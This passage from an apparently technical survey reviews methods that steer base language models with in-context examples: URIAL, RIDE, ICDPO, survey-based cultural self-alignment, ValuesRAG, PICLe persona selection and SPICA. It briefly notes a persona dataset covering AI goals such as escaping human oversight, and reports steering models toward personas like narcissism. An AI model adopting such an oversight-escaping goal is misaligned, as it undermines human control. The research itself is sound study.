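Retrieval can also bring together examples that conflict. When a user asked for a brutal roast with swearing, two of the five closest requests were for a dirty joke and a curse, and GPT-3.5 had refused both. The other three were harmless, and it had answered them normally. Given these examples, Llama 2 sometimes declined the roast politely and sometimes insulted the user. Han suspected that the mixture of refusals and ordinary answers caused the inconsistency. With fixed examples, whoever writes them can at least check the whole set in advance.

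Lin and colleagues concluded that well-written fixed examples are more effective than relevant retrieved ones, but they had not restyled the retrieved examples as they had the fixed ones. The two approaches can be combined, and retrieving from a pool of uniformly good answers might work better than either alone. ICDPO, a method discussed later in this section, provides some evidence for this.

### Which features of an example help

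Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, measured the effect of one example at a time. A base model answers a question q, first with no example and then with example c in the prompt, and a judge model grades both answers on the same six aspects that Lin and colleagues used. The "value impact" of c on aspect v is the average improvement over a set of questions:

impact(c, v) = average over q of [grade of v with c − grade of v without c]

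The candidate examples came from UltraChat, a large collection of chat dialogues, and SORRY-Bench, a dataset for testing refusals. Numbered steps for making French press coffee improved helpfulness and clarity the most, but lowered engagement by 0.70. The best example for engagement was a friendly list of bands with a sentence before and after it. The best example for safety was a refusal to write insults about a classmate, followed by a suggestion to talk to a teacher or counsellor. It raised safety by 1.95 and, perhaps surprisingly, factuality by 1.02.

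Hua and colleagues then tested these features directly. They took the 20 best examples from each source and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in a three-part structure (introduction, list, summary), at greater length, in a conversational tone, or with all three together. For the safety examples, they added a style consisting of a refusal, a reason and then guidance. The table gives the average effects.

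| Rewriting | UltraChat examples: helpfulness | UltraChat examples: engagement | UltraChat examples: all six aspects | SORRY-Bench examples: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.26 | −0.56 | +0.18 | +1.93 |
| Three-part structure | +1.19 | −1.63 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Greater length | +1.60 | −1.47 | +0.37 | +0.11 |
| Conversational tone | +1.24 | +0.75 | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| All three | +1.69 | +1.32 | +1.02 | +0.31 |
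| Refusal with guidance | not tested | not tested | not tested | +2.19 |

Informative examples work best when they are structured, long and conversational. Structure and length make answers more useful but duller, and a conversational tone corrects the dullness. Safety examples lose most of their benefit when written this way, so an author who writes every example in one house style may weaken the refusals without noticing.

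The factuality grades warrant more caution. Rewriting the UltraChat examples in a conversational tone raised their effect on factuality from 0.77 to 1.25, although a friendlier tone adds no facts. The tone might lead the model to give fuller and more accurate answers, or the judge might score friendly answers higher whether or not they are more accurate. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a model used as a judge may favor certain styles in ways that people would not.

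Their best all-round set has two informative examples in the combined style and one refusal with guidance. On Lin and colleagues' test questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, this set scored 4.60 with Mistral-7B, compared with 4.50 for URIAL. The two were practically level with Llama 2, at 4.16 and 4.15, and URIAL was slightly ahead with OLMo. The systematic search therefore mostly confirmed that the handwritten examples were already good. Its main contribution is to explain why they work and provide a procedure for writing new ones. Careful selection mattered less than style, since examples picked at random and rewritten in the same style did only slightly worse.

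### Using the examples to choose between answers

A model that samples several answers to a question will usually produce some better than others. Song, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO*, use the demonstrations a second time to pick the best. Their method, ICDPO, samples a few candidate answers with the examples d in the prompt, then scores each answer y to question x by how much the examples raise its probability:

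S(y) = log p(y | d, x) − log p(y | x)

Suppose answer A has a log-probability of −40 with the examples and −50 without them, while answer B has −35 and −38. B is more likely in both cases, but A scores higher because the examples raise its log-probability by 10, compared with 3 for B. The examples make less difference to B because it is mostly something the model would have written without them.

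The formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of fine-tuning models on people's preferences. Suppose training starts with a model p₀ and ideally ends with a model p* that gets high rewards without straying too far from p₀. The reward for an answer is then

reward(x, y) = β log [p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where β is a positive constant that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The last term depends only on the question, so it is the same for every candidate. The answer whose probability training raised the most must therefore have the highest reward. Song and colleagues replace p* with the base model plus examples. Nothing guarantees that a few examples have the same effect as ideal training, so the case for the method rests on its results.

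They tested it on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people marked one reply as better and another as worse, and graded the answers with a separate reward model on an open-ended scale. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 base model scored −31 without examples and 55 with examples and a single sampled answer. Choosing among three candidates by S raised this to 62. A refined version, which compares the answer's probability after good examples with its probability after rejected ones, reached 64. Retrieving relevant examples as well raised the score to 70, against 58 for supervised fine-tuning and 68 for DPO, both of which trained only a small set of added weights. Most of the gain comes from the examples, and the scoring adds a useful but much smaller amount. The scoring also takes more compute, because the model has to generate several answers and calculate the probability of each one twice.

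The retrieval results address a question that Lin and colleagues' comparison left open. All the example answers in this experiment came from Llama 2's chat model, so their style was fairly uniform. Relevant examples seem to help weak models most. Adding retrieval to the basic method raised the original LLaMA's score from 26 to 50, but Llama 2's only from 62 to 68 and Mistral's only from 69 to 71.

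The source of the answers mattered even more. With the replies that came with the dataset, Llama 2 scored −16 instead of 62. GPT-3.5's answers got higher reward model scores than those of Llama 2's chat model when scored directly, but they worked less well as examples, giving a score of 54. Since higher-scoring answers don't always make better examples, candidates should be tested in the prompt.

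### Choosing a set of examples

For open questions to a base model, examples that open directly, organise their detail and sound conversational are a sensible start. But models also copy the length of the examples, and graders may reward longer answers. On a test of ordinary requests, Mistral's answers averaged 277 words with the informative-only examples of Hua and colleagues and 197 with URIAL, so length may explain part of the informative-only examples' higher score. An application that needs two-sentence replies should have two-sentence examples. *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (2024) describes a way to automate the work, which optimises a shared set of example answers first and then a system prompt for each model.

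Three examples are a good default. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 4.62 with one example and 4.74 with three. Going from three to eight raised the smaller model's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 but lowered its scores on every other aspect. Song and colleagues tried one to five examples and found little benefit from the fifth. Which questions are used seems less important, since Mistral scored 4.64 with a different set of three, compared with 4.63 with the original set.

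Fixed examples are easier to check than retrieved ones, and they take less computation because the software can process them once and reuse the result for every question. Retrieval makes sense when the model is weak, the questions are varied and the author has a large pool of answers in a consistent style. The author needs to check the pool for contradictory refusals before using it.

A base model that will serve the public needs a refusal among its examples. Llama 2 scored 2.81 for safety with three informative examples from Hua and colleagues, and 4.45 when a refusal replaced one of them. Helpfulness, depth and engagement fell slightly. Including one refusal among three examples doesn't necessarily make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 2's large chat model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while its base model with URIAL suggested ten. Because refusing is also a moral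 stance, the example should refuse something that nearly all the intended users would want the model to refuse.

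## Turning survey answers into examples of a country's values

The World Values Survey asks people to choose a point on a scale or an item from a list, and people in the same country give many different answers. To turn a question into an example, Choenni and Shutova had to reduce it to a sentence with one gap, and reduce the country's answers to the word that fills it. They called their method self-alignment, but it is unrelated to the earlier SELF-ALIGN, which relies on rules written by people.

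### From a questionnaire to a prompt

The sentences came from earlier work by Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, who rewrote survey questions as statements with a missing word, such as "Religion is _ to me", and translated them into 13 languages. Each statement, or probe, has two possible completions, here "important" and "unimportant". Choenni and Shutova used 237 probes from 11 of the survey's 13 topics. They dropped economic values and post-materialism because those questions could not be converted into probes.

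Many of the original questions have longer scales, so the researchers added up the replies on each side. On a ten-point scale, 1 to 5 counted as "disagree" and 6 to 10 as "agree", and the side with more respondents became the country's answer. This discards the size of the majority, so a question that splits a country 52 to 48 produces the same example as one that splits it 95 to 5. The answer can also differ from the most common single reply. If 5 is the most common reply, at 25%, but 55% of respondents choose 6 to 10, the example's answer is still "agree". Choenni and Shutova suggest that a model could be less certain where respondents are divided, which would mean aiming for distributional alignment instead of a majority match.

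Testing one probe took four steps:

1. Put the probe to the model ten times without examples, and count how many answers match the country's majority.
2. If all ten match, leave the probe out of the rest of the test.
3. Otherwise, choose five other probes in the same language, complete them with the country's majority answers, and place them before the original probe.
4. Collect ten more answers and compare the two counts.

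(In the published text, a footnote mark follows the number 10, so it is easy to misread as 10⁴.) The researchers also randomised the order of the two options, in case a model favoured the first one.

This procedure produced the immigration prompt described earlier and another about trust in institutions. The five examples in the second prompt expressed no confidence in the press, the banks or parliament and complete confidence in the courts and the police. Llama 3 then completed a statement about the government with "no" confidence, which matched the American majority. When asked why, it wrote that the speaker distrusted institutions associated with the executive branch, and named the press and parliament. Neither belongs to the executive branch, so this was a poor explanation. Choenni and Shutova found that most of the explanations they looked at referred to the content of the examples,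 but they leave open whether such explanations reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Choosing the five examples

The researchers compared four ways to pick the examples for each probe:

- at random from the whole set
- at random from the same survey topic
- by similarity of wording, within the same topic
- by similarity of wording, across the whole set

They measured similarity with chrF++, which scores two sentences by how many short sequences of characters and words they share. For example, "Friends are important" and "Family is important" overlap a lot. The score takes little compute and needs no topic labels.

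Choosing examples by similar wording across the whole set worked best for Llama 3 in English, and both random rules did worse. Shuffling the five chosen examples made no difference.

This ranking somewhat weakens the idea behind the method, that a few statements would prompt a model to express a country's overall outlook. Random examples test that idea most directly, because a model that has recognised an American respondent from remarks about religion and trust should also do better on migration. The task is easier when the examples are worded like the question. A reader who knew nothing about the United States could work out from the five immigration statements that the speaker would reject a link between immigration and terrorism. The success of chrF++ is therefore good evidence that models extend an opinion to closely related questions, but weaker evidence that they infer a nationality.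 Anyone using the method should look for survey questions close to what users will ask.

### How many answers improved

Without examples, Llama 3 missed the American majority at least once in ten tries on 117 of the 237 probes. With the best selection rule, the match rate rose on 73% of those and fell on 18%. These are the English results for all five models:

| Model | Probes retested, of 237 | Improved | Unchanged | Worsened |
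|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 117 | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| Mistral (7B) | 103 | 70% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 103 | 70% | 17% | 14% |
| CommandR (35B) | 97 | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| BLOOMz (7B) | 197 | 51% | 13% | 31% |

(The published BLOOMz figures add up to 95%.)

Results in the other languages were broadly similar. Across all models and languages, the share of retested probes that improved ranged from 49% (BLOOMz in Urdu) to 76% (Llama 3 in Romanian), and the share that worsened ranged from 5% (CommandR in German and Turkish) to 39% (BLOOMz in Indonesian). The study covered 14 languages, including English, but tested each model only in the languages it supported. For Llama 3 and Mistral, these were English, German and Romanian.

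Each language stood for one country, so the target for German prompts was the majority answer in Germany, and the target for Urdu prompts was the majority answer in Pakistan. Choenni and Shutova acknowledge that languages don't map so neatly onto countries. The design also doesn't test whether a model can answer in English as Romanians would, which is a use many people would want. The Romanian prompts were in Romanian, so the language itself may have helped the model match Romanian views.

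To measure the size of the improvements, the researchers calculated

error reduction = (δ₀ − δ₁) / δ₀

where δ₀ is the percentage of answers that miss the majority without examples, and δ₁ is the percentage with them. If eight answers in ten were wrong and the examples cut that to two, the reduction is 75%. Most reductions were between 80% and 100%, which sounds like a nearly complete repair. But the calculation covers only the probes that improved, so losses elsewhere don't lower it. It also treats small errors generously. A probe with one wrong answer in ten needs only one more correct answer to score 100%, as Choenni and Shutova point out themselves.

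### How much of the improvement could be luck

Because of regression to the mean, retesting only the probes that failed tends to show some improvement even if the examples do nothing. If the model gives the majority answer to a probe 80% of the time, ten tries produce eight matches on average. Runs that reach ten matches are not retested, so the remaining runs average about 7.8, but a second set of ten tries will average eight again.

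The size of the effect follows from the binomial distribution. If P(k) is the probability of exactly k matches in ten tries, then

chance of seeming to improve = [P(0) × P(more than 0) + P(1) × P(more than 1) + … + P(9) × P(10)] / [1 − P(10)]

The division accounts for leaving out the probes that started with a perfect score. Here is what a researcher would see if the examples had no effect at all:

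| True match rate, with and without examples | Seems improved | Unchanged | Seems worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| 80% | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| 90% | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| 95% | 67% | 26% | 7% |

With Llama 3, 73% of probes improved, which is far above the 43% in the second row but only somewhat above the 67% in the last, so we can't rule out luck from this share alone. The other columns are more helpful, as only 9% of Llama 3's probes stayed the same, half the next-lowest figure in the table.

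The probes that nobody retested also limit how much of the improvement luck could explain. If the examples had no effect, both sets of answers would come from the same distribution, so gains and losses would roughly balance over all 237 probes. Llama 3 had about 85 gains and 21 losses among the retested probes, so about 64 of the 120 probes with perfect scores would have had to score lower on a second try. Luck can be expected to produce at most about 59 such drops, and only if every one of the 237 probes had a true match rate near 93%. In that case, about 29% of the retested probes would have stayed the same, but only about 9% did. Luck probably inflates the 73% of retested probes that improved, but it can't account for most of that figure.

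Choenni and Shutova also tried 20 answers per prompt and found no substantial change. If luck explained most of the results, they should have changed noticeably. With a true match rate of 90%, going from ten answers to 20 should reduce the apparent gains from 53% to 45% and raise the apparent losses from 18% to 33%.

Some models do better on this test than others. BLOOMz gave inconsistent answers from one try to the next, and its results are much closer to what chance would produce. In Urdu, 49% of its probes improved and 36% worsened. When CommandR missed the American majority, it usually did so in all or nearly all of the ten tries, and a model that almost never gives an answer is unlikely to start giving it by chance. CommandR's 65% is therefore better evidence than Llama 3's 73%.

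Retesting the 120 perfect probes would have been a more direct check. It would also have shown whether the examples worsen answers that were already right, which matters in practice because someone who adds examples to a prompt can't know in advance which questions the model would get wrong without them. Examples that improve 85 answers and worsen 21 are less useful if they also worsen, say, 30 that were right.

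### Would another country's answers have worked as well?

Even if the change is real, it may have little to do with the country. A probe that CommandR got wrong ten times out of ten could only stay the same or improve. If the five examples merely made the model answer at random, it would match the majority about half the time and the probe would count as improved, although the large error reductions make this explanation unlikely. But the model could also reverse its answers completely by copying, switching to "agree" because that was the answer in most of the examples. The researchers call such copying rare but suggest that it may explain some of the losses.

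Choenni and Shutova report no test of whether another country's answers would work just as well, and this is the most important gap in their evidence. Such a test would fill in the same five statements with another country's majority answers and score the result against the original country. If Pakistani answers bring a model as close to the American majority as American answers do, the examples are not conveying American values. The comparison should focus on probes where the two majorities differ, because on the others the two countries' examples may be identical.

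Other researchers have used wrong-country controls with country names rather than example answers. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) describes a test that replaced the real countries with random ones. This made little difference to models that had not been fine-tuned on survey data, and more to those that had. The paper attributes the small difference to a more general understanding of cultural contexts. Another possible explanation is that the models without fine-tuning were already making little use of the country.

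A newer experiment is closer to using survey answers as examples, because each prompt contained ten real answers from one respondent. In *Signal or Spurious Cue?*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to predict other answers by the same person. They gave the models the survey's true country, a country drawn at random from six, or no country. Giving the true country made the predictions more accurate. Giving a random country shifted them towards that country's answers by about a fifth of the difference between those answers and the six-country average. Telling the models that the country had been picked at random made no measurable difference.

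So ten answers from one person didn't give these models all the information that a country's name could. Lyu and colleagues chose seven questions on which nationality was known to help, such as whether a person had signed a petition, so the effect would probably be smaller on an average question. They also used individual answers, and ten majority answers might identify a country more clearly. Still, a shift towards a country doesn't establish that the model has understood the person, since a meaningless label also produced a shift in this experiment.

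Some controls don't need a language model. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) had two small models play respondents from 30 European Social Survey countries, and compared their average answers with a simple average of the real answers from neighbouring countries. The neighbours' average was closer to the true figures than the models' answers under every condition. A similar control for self-alignment would measure how often one country's majority answer already matches another's, for example Bulgaria's and Romania's. If they nearly always match, a high score for Romanian examples is less impressive.

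### Tests that keep every question

Selecting failed probes causes no trouble if the score covers all the questions. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, scored survey examples this way for 18 countries. They set aside five questions from each of the survey's 13 topics as material for examples and tested on the remaining 196. Their score is

score = 100 × (1 − d / d_max)

where d is the distance between the model's answers and the country's most common answers, taken over all the questions together, and d_max is the largest distance possible. It keeps the original answer scales, so a near miss costs less than an opposite answer. The models were three small reasoning models, made by training Qwen and Llama models on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

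| Model | No examples | Survey examples | Norms written from survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 61.22 | 60.38 | 61.66 |
| Llama, 8B | 64.13 | 62.05 | 65.80 |
| Qwen, 14B | 65.55 | 67.21 | 68.24 |

Examples lowered the score on two of the three models and raised it on the largest. The last column shows the scores when the examples were replaced with general statements that a model wrote from the survey answers, such as that most Americans believe in life after death. These statements did better than the examples on all three models.

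This result is much less encouraging than a 73% improvement rate, but it doesn't contradict it. Every prompt, including those without examples, already told the model that it was a person with the country's cultural background, so the examples could only add to what the country's name conveyed. Wang and colleagues also don't appear, from their description, to have chosen examples by similarity of wording. Their results do show that adding survey examples to a prompt that already names the country is risky, at least for small models.

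Larger models also have problems. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models on 180 opinion questions with answers from 15 countries. Software automatically wrote and refined a few-shot prompt, using half of the questions and their human answers for training. With this prompt, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another, so another country's people were still a better stand-in for a population than a model prompted to imitate it. The optimised prompt did better than a written instruction to take on the culture, which gave a ratio of 6.14.

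The ratio may exaggerate the failure a little. If the human figures are national averages, they will tend to lie towards the middle of the scale, while a model has to pick a single option. Khan and colleagues' second finding is harder to discount. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the option's text instead of its number, often moved a model's answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries. An apparent gain from survey examples should therefore hold up when the options change order and format. Choenni and Shutova randomised the option order, which addresses only part of this problem.

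### Retrieving people instead of majorities

Someone who held their country's majority view on all 237 probes would be very unusual, and may not exist. The survey also records each respondent's full set of answers, and researchers have begun to use those instead. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024), for example, describes how to turn 93,000 respondents' answers to 253 of the questions into plain statements such as "I feel very secure these days".

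*ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) condenses the answers of each respondent in the survey's seventh wave into a short profile. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means adding retrieved text to a prompt. A language model summarises a person's answers on each of the 13 topics, then combines the summaries into one paragraph about the person's values. It writes a separate paragraph about personal details such as age, education, religion and work. The whole survey would require more than 1.2 million topic summaries, though each only has to be written once.

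To predict how a new person would answer a question, the software compares that person's background paragraph with all the stored ones and keeps the 100 closest. A second model ranks these more carefully and selects three. The final prompt contains the new person's background, the three profiles and the question, with instructions to work out which profile fits best and infer an answer from it.

One test case paired a 63-year-old white Protestant man in the United States with a question about whether premarital sex is wrong. The profiles retrieved for him included a divorced man of 60 with progressive politics and a married man of 63 who valued moderation and tolerance. Neither profile mentioned premarital sex. The prompt shows the model some of the ways similar men differ, but the model still has to infer how their general values bear on the question.

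Seo and colleagues tested the method on six other surveys, predicting individual respondents' answers after reducing every question to two options. They compared it with giving no context, with five example answers, with a role built from the respondent's background, and with the role and examples together. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions by GPT-4o mini:

| Survey region | No context | Five examples | Role | Role and examples | ValuesRAG |
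|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 55.7 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| United States | 60.3 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 72.9 | 77.8 |
| China | 40.2 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| India | 61.1 | 58.0 | 61.6 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Latin America | 42.0 | 42.2 | 47.4 | 44.1 | 50.3 |
| Africa | 39.2 | 42.6 | 55.6 | 53.1 | 59.5 |
| Average | 49.7 | 51.2 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 62.0 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a similar picture, with averages of 51.5% for the five examples, 56.5% for the role and 59.8% for ValuesRAG.

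ValuesRAG beats self-alignment by more than ten points, but self-alignment was tested with five examples chosen at random from the test set. Choenni and Shutova had already found that random examples do worse than ones with similar wording, so ValuesRAG has not yet been compared with their best version. The fairer comparison is with the role prompt, which used the same background paragraphs. The three profiles add 4.3 points to that baseline on average, and a single profile adds 3.1. Using ten profiles lowered the average slightly for both models.

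Most of these accuracies are also low in absolute terms. With two options, always choosing the more common answer to each question would be right at least half the time in every survey, and usually much more often. The 50.3% for Latin America is no better than that. Seo and colleagues don't report this baseline, though a researcher could calculate it from the survey data alone.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Seo and colleagues held back 52 of the survey's questions and had GPT-4o mini answer them for each respondent, using a one-paragraph summary of up to 207 of that person's other answers. The model was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.5% when it was given a role based on the person's age, country, religion and other background. The gain may be so small because the summary loses the details that matter, or because the model makes poor use of them. People's answers may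 also be less consistent than either method requires. Giving the model the most relevant original answers instead of a summary would help to tell these explanations apart.

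## Selecting examples for a persona or a social group

Choenni and Shutova got their best results by choosing survey statements worded like the question. Examples chosen this way are on the right subject, but they may be weak evidence of who is speaking. Suppose a model should answer as a narcissist would, and the question is whether it enjoys giving speeches at weddings. The closest example in the pool might be "Weddings are expensive", but narcissists and other people would agree with that equally often, so it is no evidence of narcissism. "I deserve special treatment" would be much better evidence of the persona, even though it has nothing to do with weddings.

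Selecting examples by similarity can also turn up a question that a group's members disagree on or hardly care about. The answer in the prompt then reflects whoever happened to give it.

### How PICLe scores a statement

Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, choose statements that separate a persona from the model's usual outlook. They used 99 personas from an Anthropic dataset, covering personality traits, political views, religions and possible goals of AI systems, such as escaping human oversight. Each persona comes with 500 statements that fit it and 500 that contradict it. The model answers yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. For each persona, they drew examples from 700 of the statements and tested the model on the other 300.

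The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the persona's pool, which takes less than a minute on one GPU.
2. Calculate the log-probability of every statement in the pool under the copy and under the original model.
3. Score each statement x by the difference between the two.
4. Place the three statements with the highest scores in the prompt, each with its correct yes or no, and put the test question to the original model.

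The score is

δ(x) = log p(x | persona model) − log p(x | original model)

Suppose one statement has a log-probability of −40 under the persona model and −55 under the original, while another has −20 and −24. The first scores 15 and the second 4, so PICLe chooses the first, although the second is far more probable under both models. Almost any speaker might make a statement like the second. PICLe's score for examples has the same form as ICDPO's score for candidate answers.

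For narcissism, the top statement was "I am great, I am awesome; I deserve to be recognized as superior." In the other two, the speaker called most people inferior and claimed to be entitled to special treatment. Choosing by probability alone, under either model, gave three statements that a narcissist would reject, including "I still have a lot to learn".

PICLe tends to pick long, descriptive statements, which Choi and Li took as a sign that it finds the ones that express a persona most fully. The formula would favour long statements anyway, because it adds up the differences in log-probability over all the tokens. If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of every token by 0.5, a statement of 30 tokens scores 15 and one of eight tokens scores 4. Dividing the score by the number of tokens would help separate the two explanations.

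Unlike similarity, which chooses new examples for every question, PICLe uses the same three throughout, so they are as easy to check as URIAL's.

### Where PICLe's gain comes from

The main measure is action consistency, the share of test statements that the model answers as the persona would. The persona would say yes to half the statements, so guessing scores about 50%. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with three examples. In the last column, every method could choose only from statements that fit the persona, and PICLe also fine-tuned its copy of the model on only those statements.

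| Selection method | Any statement in the pool | Only statements that fit |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Random | 79.7% | 91.5% |
| Most varied | 78.2% | 92.1% |
| Most similar to the question | 84.6% | 92.4% |
| Most probable under the original model | 71.8% | 87.0% |
| PICLe | 88.1% | 93.1% |

In the middle column, PICLe outperforms random selection by 8.4 points and similarity selection by 3.5. In the last column, its lead shrinks to 1.6 and 0.7 points, and the difference from similarity is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.098 in a paired test across the 99 personas). Random examples that fit the persona also outperform PICLe's choices from the mixed pool.

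Much of PICLe's original advantage therefore probably came from selecting statements that fit the persona, without access to the labels. Choi and Li list the statements selected for six personas. Of the 18 that PICLe selected, 16 fit the persona, compared with about nine expected from random selection. Selecting by probability alone yielded five that fit under the persona model and four under the original model.

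Statements that fit the persona work better as examples, perhaps because a small model is influenced more by the statement than by the one-word answer that follows it. A narcissist's "no" to a modest statement is in principle as informative as a "yes" to a boastful one, but it also puts a modest sentence in the prompt. The advantage can't come from the model copying "yes" from the examples, because it would then get half the test wrong.

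When it is already known which statements fit a persona, filtering the pool is a better first step than a more elaborate method. Adding examples is another simple option. Ten random statements from the mixed pool scored 87.9%, about the same as three chosen by PICLe. With ten examples, PICLe reached 92.3%, compared with 88.9% for similarity-based selection, so its choices still helped somewhat when the pool was unfiltered.

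Its lead was larger on other models:

| Model | Random | Most similar | PICLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7B | 72.8% | 71.5% | 78.6% |
| GPT-J, 6B | 58.4% | 55.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13B | 71.0% | 62.9% | 76.0% |

Similar examples did worse than random ones on all three, which is good evidence that similarity to the question is an unreliable basis for choosing persona examples. The comparison may slightly understate how well similarity works, because Choi and Li measured it with each model's own internal representations rather than with a model built for retrieval. These tests also used the mixed pool, so much of PICLe's lead may again come from choosing statements that fit the persona.

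The fine-tuned copy can also be questioned directly. Without examples, it scored 65.5%, the same as the original. Its training text included statements from both sides of each persona, with no labels to show which side to take, so the copy learned the persona's subject matter but still needed examples to supply the point of view.

### Confidence and the size of the shift

Choi and Li also measured action confidence, the average probability the model gave to the answer it chose. Without examples, Llama 2's action confidence was 95.2%, although it was right only 65.5% of the time. With PICLe, its action confidence was 97.2%. A high probability therefore doesn't show that the model has taken on the persona. Two other measures use entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possibilities and low when it favours one. One measures entropy over only "yes" and "no", and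 the other measures it over the model's whole vocabulary.

The most informative of the additional measures is the degree of alteration, which compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the examples:

degree of alteration = average over test statements of Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p(v) is the token's probability with the examples and q(v) is its probability without them. The published formula has an extra minus sign, although the reported values are positive. If the examples raise the probability of "yes" from 5% to 95% and lower that of "no" from 95% to 5%, the value is 2.65 with natural logarithms.

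Choi and Li reported this measure for five personas that people might want in an assistant, such as agreeableness, and six that they probably wouldn't, such as psychopathy. These are the averages of their figures:

| Selection method | Desirable personas | Undesirable personas |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 1.35 |
| Most similar | 0.37 | 2.86 |
| PICLe | 0.19 | 2.46 |

With every selection method, the examples shifted Llama 2's answers more for each undesirable persona than for any desirable one. The model's chat training explains this well. Without examples, the model already answered much as an agreeable person would. On narcissism, it gave the persona's answer only 25.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so the examples had to reverse most of its answers.

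For neuroticism, similar examples produced a shift of 3.60, while PICLe's produced a shift of 1.16. The larger shift is not necessarily better, because the measure doesn't show whether the additional movement was towards neurotic answers or just away from the original ones.

A high consistency score does not always show that the model has adopted an outlook. Choi and Li combined pairs of personas by taking three examples from each. Consistency rose from 32.4% to 71.3% for narcissism with psychopathy, and from 65.0% to 99.3% for risk-averse with risk-seeking, although no single attitude to risk would satisfy both personas in the second pair. The model may have told the risk-averse and risk-seeking statements apart by their wording and answered each set accordingly.

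### Later tests of selection rules

*IROTE* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced its own method and also compared PICLe with selecting examples by similarity. It averaged scores from eight tests of values, morality and personality on a scale of 0 to 100. On a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the average was 67.7 without examples, 66.7 with similar examples and 77.4 with PICLe. On a Mistral model of the same size, the averages were 68.1, 62.4 and 78.0. Similar examples again did worse than expected, this time scoring lower than no examples on both models.

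PICLe's benefit depended on the test. On a set of controversial questions, it raised Qwen's score from 32.7 to 79.1. But when the examples came from one moral questionnaire and the test was a newer version with differently phrased items, Qwen scored 8.00 with PICLe and 7.99 with no examples, and PICLe slightly lowered Mistral's score. Statements that convey a persona in one format may not do so in another.

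PICLe also requires access to the model's probabilities and a copy of the model to fine-tune, which rules out many commercial models. Bai and colleagues could not include it in their GPT-4o tests because they lacked access to the probabilities. One could choose the statements with an open model and put them in a closed model's prompt, but they might not best distinguish the persona from the closed model's defaults.

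The closest evidence for more recent commercial models concerns individual people. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 predict the answers of 500 members of a Dutch survey panel. Each prompt contained the person's background and a written summary of their earlier answers. Adding the most relevant original answers raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. For GPT-5.4, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 52.9% with answers chosen by shared words and to 53.1% with answers chosen by meaning. The two selection methods performed almost equally on all three models. The experiment did not test a likelihood-ratio rule like PICLe's, so it does not show whether that approach would help these models more.

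Relevance can also mean how well one answer predicts another. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that instructs a model to select the five survey items most useful for predicting people's answers to a target question. This approach could link questions that share no words, such as those about church attendance and views on divorce, if the model has learned that the answers are correlated.

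### From a persona to a group

A selection rule designed for personality traits may caricature a social group. PICLe selects statements that are much more likely from the persona than from the original model, and for narcissism the most extreme statements are suitable. But suppose 10% of a social group would make one statement, compared with 0.5% of other people, which is a ratio of 20. Another statement, which 80% of the group and 40% of others would make, has a ratio of only 2. Selecting by ratio would put the first statement in the prompt, although 90% of the group would not make it.

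*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives a related warning that a demographic phrase in a prompt may trigger an exaggerated association. If a model's answers change, the prompt has had an effect, but the change may be towards a stereotype. It therefore makes sense to require that an example for a group reflect something most members agree on.

### How SPICA finds a group's norms

*SPICA* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025), short for "Scenarios for Pluralistic In-Context Alignment", builds this requirement into retrieval. It starts with a bank of scenarios, each containing a user request, several possible responses and ratings of those responses by individual members of each group. Individual ratings matter because an average can't show whether the members agreed.

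The requests came from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models. Chen and colleagues kept conversations in which the participants had been asked to discuss values or controversy, and had models write five kinds of response to each request:

- a polite refusal
- a brief factual answer
- a detailed factual answer
- an overview of different perspectives
- a definite opinion or recommendation

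The researchers recruited 544 Americans in four groups, defined by party (Democrat or Republican) and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. Participants rated how appropriate each response was, from 1 to 5, and separately rated the general strategy behind it.

Two measures then describe how useful a scenario is as an example for a group. Stability is high when members agree about each response:

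stability = − average over responses y of [average over members m of (r(m, y) − mean rating of y)²]

Contrast is high when members clearly prefer some responses to others:

contrast = average over members m of [average over responses y of (r(m, y) − m's mean rating)²]

In both formulas, r(m, y) is member m's rating of response y. (The published formula for contrast uses the same symbol for the mean as the one for stability, but Chen and colleagues describe it as the variance between the responses for each person.)

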